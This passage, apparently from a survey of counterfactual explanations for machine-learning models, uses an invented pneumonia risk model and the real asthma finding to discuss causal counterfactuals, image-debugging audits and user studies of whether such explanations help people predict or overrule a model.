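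Altmeyer and colleagues change how the model is trained rather than how the search works. During training, a program repeatedly generates changed cases for the network. The training penalises the network when a changed case reaches the target class but doesn't resemble real members of that class. The program also saves unfinished changed cases and uses them as adversarial examples to make the network more robust to them. Developers can mark some features as unchangeable, which makes the network less sensitive to them.

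They report that this made changed cases up to 90% less implausible, reduced the size of the change needed to reach a valid case with protected features by 19% on average, and made the networks more robust to adversarial examples. Those are their own measurements, and a changed case that scores as more plausible doesn't necessarily help anyone understand the model. The method works by training a different model, so it can't help a hospital that has already bought its software. Protecting a feature such as age may suit lenders, but age is a risk factor in pneumonia, and a model that gave it less weight could be worse at identifying the patients in danger.

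## What a changed case shows about the model and about the world

When the doctor deletes asthma from the pneumonia patient's record, the invented model's risk estimate rises from 11.9% to 37.8%. This one run shows that the model returns a higher risk for this patient when the record says "no asthma". More runs can't show whether the patient would actually have been in more danger without asthma, because the model only captures which features went along with death in past records.

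### From the record to the patient

On David Lewis's account, the claim about the patient is true if the risk is higher in the closest possible world where the patient doesn't have asthma. Suppose the hospital usually sends people with both pneumonia and asthma to intensive care. In one world without the asthma, the patient still goes there, so the treatment stays the same but the hospital departs from its usual practice. In another, the hospital follows its usual practice and the patient is treated differently. Either world could count as the closest, and the risk may be higher in one and lower in the other.

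The computer scientist Judea Pearl makes such choices explicit by writing an equation for each variable. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, summarise his method. Each equation computes a variable from its direct causes and a background term, which covers everything the equations leave out. Working out a counterfactual then takes three steps:

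1. Abduction: infer the background terms from what actually happened.
2. Action: set the variable in question to its new value.
3. Prediction: recompute everything that depends on that variable, keeping the same background terms.

Suppose these two equations describe what really happens to pneumonia patients at a hospital:

days in intensive care = 7 × asthma + u

z = −5 + 0.05 × age + 1 (if the patient has low blood pressure) + 2 × asthma − 0.5 × days in intensive care

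Asthma is 1 for patients who have it and 0 for the others, and z converts to a risk of death as before. The background term u covers anything else that affects the length of stay. (To keep the example short, the equation for z has no background term.)

An earlier patient, aged 70 with low blood pressure and asthma, spent eight days in intensive care. The equation gives seven days plus u, so u must be 1, perhaps because a bed was free for an extra day. If asthma is set to 0, the stay becomes 7 × 0 + 1 = 1 day, so changing one feature has changed another, and z becomes −1.

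| Case | Days in intensive care | z | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, as it happened | 8 | −2.5 | 7.6% |
| No asthma, care recomputed | 1 | −1.0 | 26.9% |
| No asthma, care held at eight days | 8 | −4.5 | 1.1% |
| Asthma, sent home | 0 | 1.5 | 81.8% |

At this hospital, the patient really would have been in more danger without asthma, because they would have received a week less intensive care. Asthma itself is still harmful, since removing it while holding the care at eight days lowers the risk from 7.6% to 1.1%. A doctor deciding whether a similar patient can go home needs a different comparison from these two, because that decision changes the care and leaves the asthma as it is. The risk at home is 81.8%.

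Suppose a developer fits a model to this hospital's records, which don't include the days in intensive care. Most patients with asthma had about seven days, so the model gives asthma a weight of roughly 2 − 0.5 × 7 = −1.5, the same as in the invented formula. The model is fairly accurate for patients who get the usual care, but using it to decide admissions would mean turning away a patient who would probably die at home.

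Pearl's method needs the right equations, and records alone usually can't supply them, because different causal models can fit the same data. Eight days in intensive care fixed the background value u at exactly 1, but if several values fit what happened, the calculation has to weight each one by its probability.

### Taking the model's word about the world

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether people mistake claims about a model for claims about the world. They asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Participants considered nine facts about him, from his education to whether he owned an office plant or rented a penthouse. One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI system had used these facts to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third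 group also read a counterfactual for every fact, such as that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

Everyone rated how strongly they would recommend each change to Tom to raise his salary. People who had read the counterfactuals recommended the changes significantly more strongly than either of the other groups. But their ratings of how well the facts predict salary weren't significantly higher than those of people who had seen only the AI's prediction. The counterfactuals therefore seem to have changed what people believed about causes, even though the system had no information about causes.

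Tešić and Hahn wrote the counterfactuals themselves, and each of the nine changes was enough on its own to reverse the prediction. Few real models would behave like that, so the size of the effect may be different for them. In a second experiment, the effect shrank when they pointed out that AI systems capture correlations and not necessarily causes, a warning that a software vendor could add in one sentence.

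### The asthma rule in the real pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s, an American project on the cost of health care tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods, using the records of 9,847 patients to build the models and 4,352 more to test them.

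*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features as the invented model does. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Another program in the project was less accurate but learned rules that people could read. One was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying.

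The team took the rule to the project's doctors. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors said the pattern was probably real. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually sent these patients directly to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than other patients. According to slides by Caruana (2017), people with asthma also often seek care sooner. Neither explanation implies that asthma is protective, and both suggest that sending these patients home would be dangerous.

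Accuracy on past data couldn't expose the problem. The test patients had been through the same system of care as the training patients, so treating asthma as a good sign made predictions about them more accurate. Cooper and colleagues wanted to help doctors choose between hospital and home, but they studied only hospital patients. Their data therefore included nobody treated at home, which the model might recommend.

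A different accuracy measure wouldn't have solved this. In *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule-based decision support models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) worried about models that would send home patients who ought to be in hospital, and observed that the most accurate model isn't necessarily the best at avoiding this error. They were right, but penalising such errors more heavily only helps if they appear as errors in the records, and the patients with asthma had mostly survived, so sending them home would mostly not have counted as an error.

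The project's developers chose logistic regression over the neural networks. The regression model had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could see the weight and change it. They could have repaired the networks too, for instance by removing the asthma feature, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody knew about. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received especially aggressive treatment, and a network could have learned to recommend sending them home.

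Caruana and colleagues later trained a more modern readable model on 14,199 patients from the project. It adds up a separate curve for each of 46 features and a few terms for pairs of features. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues again suspect that earlier and more aggressive care is the reason, but call for further investigation before anyone edits those terms. Changed cases could probably have exposed all three effects in a neural network too, but someone with medical knowledge would still have had to pick them out from the effects of the other 43 features.

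### Working out what went wrong

A doctor who gets an unexpected prediction can start by checking the input. The asthma might belong to another patient's record, or a value might not mean what it appears to mean. In the project's data, 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, which meant that nobody had measured it or that someone had assumed it was normal. Caruana and colleagues found no recorded heart rates between 40 and 120. A doctor who entered a normal rate of 72 would therefore have given the model a value that was absent from its training data.

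If the input is right, the next step is to find which changes, alone or in combination, reverse the output, and compare them with medical knowledge. It helps to write down the expected direction of each effect before running the model.

The doctor can run the model on changed versions of other patients' records to see whether the effect is general, but only real outcomes show whether the model is right to rely on it. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for misleading cues in text classifiers, uses real examples in which a cue points to the wrong label. It compares how often the classifier gives that label in those examples and in examples without the cue. For pneumonia, the doctor could make a similar comparison among patients who died. If the model had rated 30 of 50 patients with asthma as low-risk, but only 40 of 200 without it, it would have missed 60% of the deaths among patients with asthma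 and 20% among those without.

That gap would be strong evidence that the model relies on asthma, but it wouldn't prove that the reliance is a mistake. A model that correctly predicts lower risk for young patients will also miss a larger share of the deaths among them.

| What the doctor finds | What it points to | What would help confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has never had asthma, and correcting the record reverses the advice | A data error | The source of the wrong entry |
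| The model responds sensibly to its inputs, but they leave out what worries the doctor, such as the patient's confusion | Missing information | Outcomes for similar patients with that problem |
| Removing a disease raises the risk for one patient after another, and medicine offers no reason | A misleading correlation | Outcomes for patients who had the disease but not the treatment that usually goes with it |
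| The reversing change makes medical sense, and similar patients did as well as the model predicted | A mistaken expectation | The same outcomes under the care that the doctor is now considering |

The real asthma rule doesn't fit into just one row. It was a misleading correlation because information about treatment was missing. But checking it against outcomes would have made the doctors' expectation look mistaken, since patients with asthma did die less often. Telling these two explanations apart would have required data on patients with asthma who had not received the special care. If the hospitals had given that care to every patient with asthma, no analysis of the records could have separated the effect of the disease from that of the treatment. Caruana and colleagues point out that it usually isn't ethical to vary patients' care just to get better data.

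Other patterns are ambiguous even without a hidden treatment. In the later model, predicted risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues list five possible reasons for such details: the model has fitted noise, age is correlated with another feature, age interacts with another feature, age is a proxy for something unrecorded, or the jump is real. Retirement might explain the jump at 67 by changing people's insurance or willingness to seek care. Training on a different sample would help rule out noise, but a jump that appeared again could still have any of the other causes.

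### Diagnosing mistakes in images

An image has no field for "stripes" or "blur" that can be edited the way a diagnosis can be deleted from a table. In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021) instead change concepts in the network's internal representation of the image. For each concept, they typically collect 100 images that show it and 100 that don't, and find the direction in that representation that separates the two sets. Given a zebra that the network has labelled as a dog, their program adds or subtracts amounts of 168 concepts until the network gives the right answer. It favours changes to only a few concepts and can't add one that the image already contains. A high score for stripes means that more stripes would have helped the network label the image correctly.

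Researchers tested the method on 20 image classifiers that they had trained with planted faults, so they knew the faults in advance. In one network's training photographs, for example, every dog was in snow. They then applied the method to that network's mistakes on dogs without snow. On average, the method ranked the planted cue among the top three concepts for 95% of the mistakes, compared with 4% for networks without the planted fault.

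The method was also applied to a classifier of skin conditions. For 23 of the 24 images of allergic contact dermatitis on dark skin that the classifier got wrong, the method picked out dark skin as one of the three concepts that counted most against the right answer. The training data contained 259 images of this condition on the lightest skin and only 24 on dark skin. The concept score alone couldn't show where the problem came from, but these counts make the shortage of dark-skin training images a convincing explanation.

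On chest X-rays, the method attributed all 150 mistakes that Abid and colleagues examined to the side view, and the network's training data did contain no side views. But they had chosen only side-view images and had put "lateral view" on the list of concepts, so this was more a confirmation than a discovery. When the true cause isn't on the list, the method returns related concepts that may hint at it. It also needs access to the network's internals and the correct answer for each image, so a developer can use it to investigate known mistakes, but a doctor who isn't sure whether the model is wrong can't. The researchers did not test whether the explanations help people.

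In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) examined five programs that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless marks that resemble it. For each program, they trained image generators to turn a photograph into two realistic versions, one that the program would call benign and one that it would call malignant. They trained the generators to alter only attributes that affect the program's output. Two dermatologists then compared the versions across thousands of images and recorded every difference they saw, without working from a fixed list of attributes.

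All five programs relied heavily on how dark the mark was, as dermatologists do. Some also responded to hair, skin texture or a pink tint in the surrounding skin. DeGrave and colleagues checked the effect of tint by shifting the colours of 20,260 images. One program made more benign predictions on pinker images and another made more malignant ones, as expected from the generated pairs. They couldn't check most of the other attributes this way, because there is no reliable method for changing only one of them, such as a pigment pattern.

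They also explained individual mistakes, which turned out to be of quite different kinds:

- One program raised a false alarm over a dark mark with an irregular pigment pattern. The dermatologists on the team would have ordered a biopsy too, so this was a hard case and not evidence of a faulty rule.
- The same program raised another false alarm partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves, which probably has nothing to do with cancer.
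- A different program missed a melanoma that it might have recognised if the mark had been lighter, the skin redder and the hair sparser. Dermatologists don't usually read dark pigment as reassuring. But the image came from a magnifying skin camera, and this program had trained only on ordinary photographs, so the wrong type of input may also be to blame.

The changed images show only that hair affects one program's output. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), co-author Roxana Daneshjou suggests that the program's training set might have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. That is a reasonable guess, but checking it would require looking at the training images, and the makers of two of the five programs have not published how they trained them.

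In the same study, the malignant versions often had darker skin around the mark, especially for a program trained only on light skin. A generator can't separate dark skin from dim lighting, so the program might be responding to either or both. DeGrave and colleagues consider both worrying, since cameras often reproduce dark skin poorly. But the remedies would differ, and photographs of the same skin under different lights could show which remedy is needed.

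### How people correct a misclassified image

*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) compared people's counterfactual explanations of misclassified handwritten digits and simple doodles with those that several algorithms produced for the same images. People made larger, meaningful edits that brought the image closer to a typical member of the other class, while most algorithms look for the smallest edit that would change the model's answer.

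Delaney and colleagues treat the human edits as the standard and conclude that the algorithms fall short of it. That seems right if the aim is an explanation that people find natural, but large edits make it harder to find the cause of an error. Someone who redraws a badly written 7 as a textbook 7 has probably fixed several things at once, so even if the network now classifies it correctly, nobody knows which of them mattered. The redrawn digit shows what the person thinks a 7 should look like, whereas the smallest edit that changes the prediction shows where the network's decision boundary is. A developer could start from the person's version and undo one change at a time until the mistake comes back.

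### Recent audits with generated images

Developers now use generated images to look for shortcuts, which are cues that go along with the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives the basic logic. If an image generator changes a feature that shouldn't matter and the classifier's answer changes, the classifier may have learned a shortcut. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture.)

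A changed image can mislead an audit because the generator that produced it can make mistakes. Xing and colleagues built a system that applies Pearl's three steps to chest X-rays. It runs an image backwards through the generator to recover the background factors, changes one property, and runs the generator forwards again. The property might be the patient's age or sex, or whether the X-rays passed through the chest from the front or the back. An audit that uses these images therefore depends on a claim about the world, such as how the same chest would have looked if X-rayed from the other side, as well as a claim about the classifier.

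Xing and colleagues used separate classifiers to check what had changed. When they changed the view, the images showed the new view 99.6% of the time and kept the patient's sex 94.8% of the time, but they kept the presence or absence of fluid around the lungs only 72.6% of the time. Errors by the checking classifier may explain some of that shortfall. Where the images really did change the fluid, an audited program could change its answer because of the fluid, and an auditor would wrongly blame the view. Xing and colleagues report that their images still helped detect and reduce shortcut learning in a medical classifier.

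Someone also has to judge which changes shouldn't matter. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a "teacher" compares each original image with its changed version and either discards the changed version or adds it to the classifier's training data. In some experiments the teacher is a person. As a control, another teacher decides at random, to check that any improvement comes from the feedback and not just from extra images. In most experiments the teacher is a second network trained on data without the planted shortcut, but a hospital that had such a network would have little need to repair the faulty one.

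Realistic images make it easier to mistake what a model has learned for a fact about the world. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* reports changed pictures of the retina that eye specialists could hardly distinguish from real ones. It proposes showing people with diabetic eye disease how their eyes might look after good or poor control of their blood sugar. But a classifier guided the generation of these pictures, so they show what the classifier associates with a healthier or sicker eye. Predicting how a particular patient's eye will change would require evidence about how the disease responds to treatment, such as photographs of real patients taken over several years.

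## Do counterfactuals help people predict a model?

If a changed case has helped the doctor understand the pneumonia model, the doctor should be better able to guess the model's advice about the next patient, which experimenters can measure. It is easier to ask people how satisfied they are with an explanation or how much they trust the system, but people can be satisfied with an explanation that has taught them very little.

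Tests with people are fairly rare in research on counterfactual explanation. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on the topic. Only 21% of them included any such test, and about 7% tested the specific properties of the method they proposed.

### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both of the simulation tests that Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed, but first had to fix a flaw in forward simulation. Volunteers in that test read an explanation of the output they have to predict, and many explanations reveal it. LIME's explanations, for example, include the model's predicted probability. A counterfactual also reveals the output when there are only two possible outputs. Anyone who reads "without asthma, the advice would have been to admit" knows that the actual advice was not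 to admit, even if they understand nothing else about the model.

Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of cases and tested people on another. Participants first studied 16 cases with the model's predictions but no explanations, and predicted its output for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations added, and predicted the output for the new cases again. They couldn't look at the studied cases while predicting. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations, though seeing the 16 cases twice may also have helped.

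Hase and Bansal also changed the counterfactual test. They showed people a case, the model's output for it and an edited version of the case, then asked what the model would return for the edited version. The original test asked people what must change to get another output. Hase and Bansal's version is easier to run on a large scale than asking people to invent edits. In the second round, participants could also read an explanation, but only of the original case.

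The model was right about half of the cases and wrong about the other half. Without this balance, participants could have scored well on the forward test by giving the true answer and ignoring the model, which normally classified more than 80% of cases correctly. The model's output also stayed the same for half of the edited cases, so participants could not do well by always answering "it changes".

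### Few clear gains

The participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and they completed 39 tests between them. Some predicted whether a neural network would call a sentence from a film review positive or negative. Others predicted whether a network would put a person's income above $50,000. Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation:

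- LIME lists the most important features with their weights.
- Anchor gives a rule under which the prediction will very probably stay the same.
- Prototype shows a similar known case.
- Decision Boundary shows a changed case that gets the other output, and the edits that lead to it one by one.
- Composite combines the other four.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people received explanations. The first two columns split the answers by type of data, and the last two split the same answers by type of test. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

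| | Film reviews | Income | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the twenty changes are significant, and we would expect about one by chance even if no explanation worked. Changed cases had no clear effect in any column. But the experiment was small, and the 95% confidence interval for changed cases on the counterfactual test runs from about −9 to +14 points, so it doesn't rule out a useful benefit or some harm.

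One of the film reviews shows how a counterfactual can fail to help. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Participants had to predict its answer after an edit that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". The counterfactual they saw as an explanation instead replaced "bittersweet" with "sappy", "form" with "link" and "rich" with "unique". The network classified both altered sentences as negative, but it is hard to see how anyone could have inferred one result from the other. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers were right, and no method improved on the first round.

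Participants also rated from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed them why the system made its prediction. On the income data, they gave Composite an average of 5.10, second only to LIME, although it had raised their accuracy by just 0.3 percentage points. In the counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who rated an explanation more highly were more likely to predict correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range for income was almost the same. A small relationship is still possible, but asking people whether an explanation is good doesn't seem a reliable way to find out whether it helps them predict the system.

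### An app for drivers who have been drinking

Warren and colleagues did find a benefit. They asked 127 people to test an app that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app uses a standard formula with five features: units of alcohol, body weight, time spent drinking, gender, and whether the person's stomach was full or empty. In a training phase, people judged 40 drinkers and learned the app's answer after each judgement.

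Three groups received different feedback. One group read counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another read causal explanations, for example that he was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new drinkers without feedback or explanations. The satisfaction and trust figures are totals from questionnaires.

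| Group | Correct predictions, both phases | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Description only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the control group, by 4.6 percentage points, or about two more right answers in 40. That difference is over half a standard deviation, based on the reported averages and spreads, although Warren and colleagues give the effect size as 0.22. The counterfactual group didn't predict significantly better than the causal group, but people were much more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, and trusted the app more after reading them.

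People also got better with practice at judging from gender and stomach fullness, but not from units, weight or time. This pattern didn't differ significantly between the groups, so it seems to come from practice and not from the explanations. It therefore doesn't show that counterfactuals work best for features with only a few categories. Warren and colleagues suggest that the number of possible values matters. Time spent drinking had 60 different values and weight had 36, while gender and stomach fullness had two each.

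The pneumonia model shows why a counterfactual about a number, such as age, can be hard to learn from. "At 83, the advice would have been to admit" gives the cut-off age only for patients with both low blood pressure and asthma. The cut-off is 53 for patients with low blood pressure alone, 73 for those with neither condition and 103 for those with asthma alone. A doctor needs to know all four cut-offs to predict the model's advice reliably. The lesson about asthma is easier to apply to other patients, because removing asthma always raises the predicted risk, even when the advice stays the same.

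### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Most people already know that drinking more, or drinking on an empty stomach, puts a driver closer to the limit. Later experiments tested whether this knowledge matters by presenting the same cases as chemicals that might be unsafe to handle. Units of alcohol became pH, for example, and a full stomach became an obscure technical rating. In the first of these experiments, 177 people read 16 cases with either counterfactual or causal explanations, then predicted the app's decisions about 16 new ones. They were right 66% of the time about drinkers and 56% of the time about chemicals, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

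People again found counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations but predicted no better with them, whether the subject was drinking or chemicals. Familiarity therefore affected people's scores but not how the two kinds of explanation compared. Since everyone got an explanation, the experiment doesn't show how much of the 66% came from explanations and how much from what people already knew.

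In the second experiment, other people decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. Those who had read counterfactuals agreed with the app more often. The advantage wasn't consistent, since counterfactuals led to clearly better decisions on eight of the 16 cases and causal explanations did on six.

*Let's go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2023) describes another experiment, by Dai and colleagues (2022), that found no benefit from counterfactuals. Participants did prediction and diagnosis tasks about farming and about an abstract subject. Some got counterfactuals, some got "prefactual" explanations (about what would happen if something were to change), and some got bare descriptions. The three groups performed similarly and gave similar ratings of helpfulness.

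### Learning to feed aliens

Kuhl and colleagues chose a subject that no player could already know anything about. Players look after a pack of aliens and, in each of 12 rounds, decide how many leaves of each of five plants to feed them. A decision tree trained on invented data determines how the pack grows or shrinks. After every two rounds, players see a summary of their choices. Half of them also see counterfactuals showing a different selection of leaves that would have done better.

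In the first experiment, with 39 players, the growth of a player's alien pack depended on a combination of three plants. By the last round, no player without counterfactuals had grown their pack above the minimum of two aliens. Players with counterfactuals were significantly ahead from round 9. In the second experiment, with 43 players and only two relevant plants, players with counterfactuals were ahead from round 5.

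These are large effects, but players could feed their aliens well without understanding the model, because the counterfactual contains a better diet that they can copy in the next round. Participants in the internship experiment similarly copied the courses that their counterfactual implied. Players' answers after the game about which plants had mattered are better evidence of understanding. In the first experiment, players with counterfactuals classified 3.0 plants correctly on average, compared with 1.9 for the others. In the second, the averages were 3.2 and 3.0, and the difference was not significant. But in that experiment, all the players with counterfactuals recognised that the main growth plant mattered, compared with 57% of the others.

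The players with counterfactuals also found their feedback more helpful in both experiments, so here the ratings and the performance agreed.

*For Better or Worse* (2023) compares upward counterfactuals, which describe how a choice could have turned out better, with downward ones, which describe how it could have turned out worse. In another feeding task, upward counterfactuals improved people's performance, while downward ones helped no more than no explanation. *For Better or Worse* suggests that upward counterfactuals suit someone trying to improve their choices.

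The drinking and chemical experiments had the opposite result. When people made their own decisions, counterfactuals helped more than causal explanations on the safe cases, where they described how someone could have been over the limit. The two findings are compatible if the best direction depends on the task, since a player wants to find a better diet and a driver wants to avoid a dangerous mistake. A doctor trying to understand a surprising risk estimate has neither aim, so it isn't clear which direction would help more.

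### Ranges instead of single points

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary counterfactuals against a newer kind that gives a range for each feature. For the pneumonia patient, a range might be "at any age from 83 to 90, the advice would have been to admit". With a range, people know whether a change slightly larger than the smallest one would also change the prediction.

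The experiment split 236 people into four groups. One group received no explanation, and the other three received feature importance scores, single-point counterfactuals or ranges, respectively. Everyone estimated the prices of houses in the Netherlands. The AI was a random forest that used ten features, including living area, year of construction and number of bathrooms. The counterfactuals described what would have made the AI predict a price 50,000 lower.

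For the first 20 houses, participants saw the AI's prediction and, except in the control group, an explanation. They then estimated the true price. People shown ranges made significantly smaller errors than the control group, by about 0.16 of a standard deviation on Röber and colleagues' transformed scale. The improvements for single-point counterfactuals (0.12, p = 0.079) and importance scores (0.10, p = 0.163) were not significant.

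For the next 20 houses, participants saw only the features and estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction. After each house, they learned both answers, and everyone except the control group also read an explanation. No group was significantly better than another at either estimate.

The results don't support Röber and colleagues' conclusion that ranges are clearly superior to the other explanations for understanding, because the three types of explanation didn't differ significantly from one another. An improvement of 0.16 that reaches significance is almost the same result as one of 0.12 that just misses it. The first task is also a weak test of understanding. The AI's prediction was on the screen, so people could improve their estimates just by staying closer to it. The second task tested directly whether people could predict the AI, and ranges didn't help there.

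### Can a metric replace the test?

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so developers usually compare counterfactual methods by computing how close the changed cases are to the original, how few features they alter and how realistic they are. These scores would be a reasonable substitute if they matched what people find useful.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compares seven such metrics with ratings from 167 people. The researchers generated counterfactuals for models that predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese someone is, and whether a patient has heart disease, and selected 85 for the study. Each person rated 12 of them for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction, so each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings.

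Across all 85, only one of the seven metrics, the trust score, was significantly correlated with the combined rating (0.31). The trust score measures how much nearer a changed case lies to real examples of its predicted class than to examples of any other class. The other six correlations were all below 0.1 in absolute value.

The results also varied a lot between topics. For mushrooms, several metrics had fairly strong negative correlations with the ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, a different set of metrics had positive correlations (0.37 to 0.52), and for heart disease no correlation was significant. Liedeker and colleagues take the mushroom result to mean that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. But the answers ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and they don't say whether they reversed this scale before calculating the correlations. If they didn't,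 the mushroom result means that people preferred more and larger changes.

No metric worked consistently, whichever way the scale ran. Combining metrics didn't help much either. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations in several kinds of predictive model, and most did worse than guessing the average rating. However, the study had only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per subject, so it could reliably detect only large correlations, of 0.5 or more. Weaker relationships may exist.

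Even a metric that predicted people's ratings perfectly might not predict their understanding. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings were correlated with correct predictions, and in the drinking experiments, people preferred one kind of explanation but learned equally well from another. An earlier Alien Zoo experiment by Kuhl and colleagues provides a more direct comparison. They report that requiring counterfactuals to be plausible could make them less useful to players, although most developers would consider plausibility an improvement.

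Another way to avoid recruiting people is to simulate them. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* trained a program on the information that a user would see and tested whether the program could answer the user's question. It did not include counterfactual methods. If the program fails, the explanations probably don't contain the answer, but people may still fail when the program succeeds. For example, a program given hundreds of changed cases from the pneumonia model could work out all four cut-off ages, but few doctors could do that by reading the same cases.

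### Why the results disagree

The results differ largely because the studies gave people different tasks. Counterfactuals helped most in the Alien Zoo, where they showed players a better move to copy. In the first drinking experiment, where people had to predict the model with only a new case in front of them, the benefit was 4.6 points. Röber et al. and Dai et al. found no significant benefit on such tasks, and neither did Hase and Bansal for their changed cases.

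Whether explanations seem to help also depends on what is measured. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues (2021) with an app that advises people with diabetes on insulin doses. Contrastive rules helped people identify which feature had determined the app's advice, but didn't help them predict what it would advise. So a person can learn that asthma mattered in one case without learning enough to predict the model's output in the next.

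Another explanation, from Kuhl and colleagues, is that people learn more by acting and getting feedback than by reading examples. They contrast their game with an experiment by Lim and colleagues (2009), in which people read explanations before taking a separate test and gained nothing from the "what if" ones. Practice probably does help, but participants in the house-price experiment got feedback after each of the first 40 houses, and explanations still didn't make them better at predicting the AI.

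The housing task was also harder, because it had ten features instead of five and people had to predict a price instead of choosing between two answers. Röber and colleagues also set their software never to change a house's postcode area, energy efficiency or monument status. Someone could read dozens of these counterfactuals without learning how much energy efficiency added to the predicted price. The fixed features had few possible values, and people had learned that kind of feature most easily in the drinking experiment. A fairer test of counterfactuals would let these features vary.

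### Expected and unexpected predictions

None of these experiments compared how much people learned from expected and unexpected predictions. Studies by Maruf and colleagues and by Riveiro and Thill did separate the two, but they measured which explanations participants preferred or found appropriate, not whether participants could predict the system afterwards.

The closest evidence comes from another version of the drinking and chemical experiments, in which the experimenters reversed all the app's decisions. It now called people under the limit when they were over it, and its explanations were reversed to match (for example, a drinker would have been over the limit with fewer units). After reading 16 such cases, 184 people predicted the app's decisions about 16 more. They were right 52% of the time about chemicals but only 42% about drinkers, which is worse than guessing. Counterfactuals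 helped no more than causal explanations.

People apparently kept predicting what a sensible app would decide, even after 16 examples of an app that did the opposite. Similarly, a doctor could see that asthma lowered the pneumonia model's risk estimate for one patient and still expect it to raise the estimate for the next. But an app that is always wrong is an extreme case, and people may find it easier to learn a single odd rule in a model that otherwise makes sense.

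Several other experiments came close to testing surprise. Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, but separated the two when analysing people's ratings, not their accuracy. Liedeker and colleagues asked people whether each prediction was accurate, then averaged the answer with four other ratings. Röber and colleagues had people estimate the AI's price for 20 houses before revealing it, so the researchers know how far off each guess was.

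Warren and colleagues also made people guess before they saw the app's answer, and about four in ten guesses didn't match it. They published their data, so other researchers could check whether people who had just guessed wrong learned more from a counterfactual than from a plain correction.

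## Do counterfactuals help people decide when to follow or overrule a model?

A doctor who can perfectly predict the pneumonia model's advice still has to judge whether it is right for a particular patient. When the doctor disagrees with the model, the doctor can err by following it or by overruling it.

### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose a person and a model answer the same yes-or-no question about many cases. The model is right 85% of the time and the person 75%. Their errors are independent, so the model is equally accurate whether the person is right or wrong.

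| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 63.75% | 21.25% |
| Model wrong | 11.25% | 3.75% |

The person and the model disagree when exactly one of them is right, which happens in 21.25 + 11.25 = 32.5% of cases. The model is right in 65.4% of those disagreements. Someone who always follows the model scores 85%, and someone who always chose the right answer when they disagreed would score 63.75 + 32.5 = 96.25%. In the remaining 3.75% of cases, both give the same wrong answer, so no disagreement alerts the person to the error.

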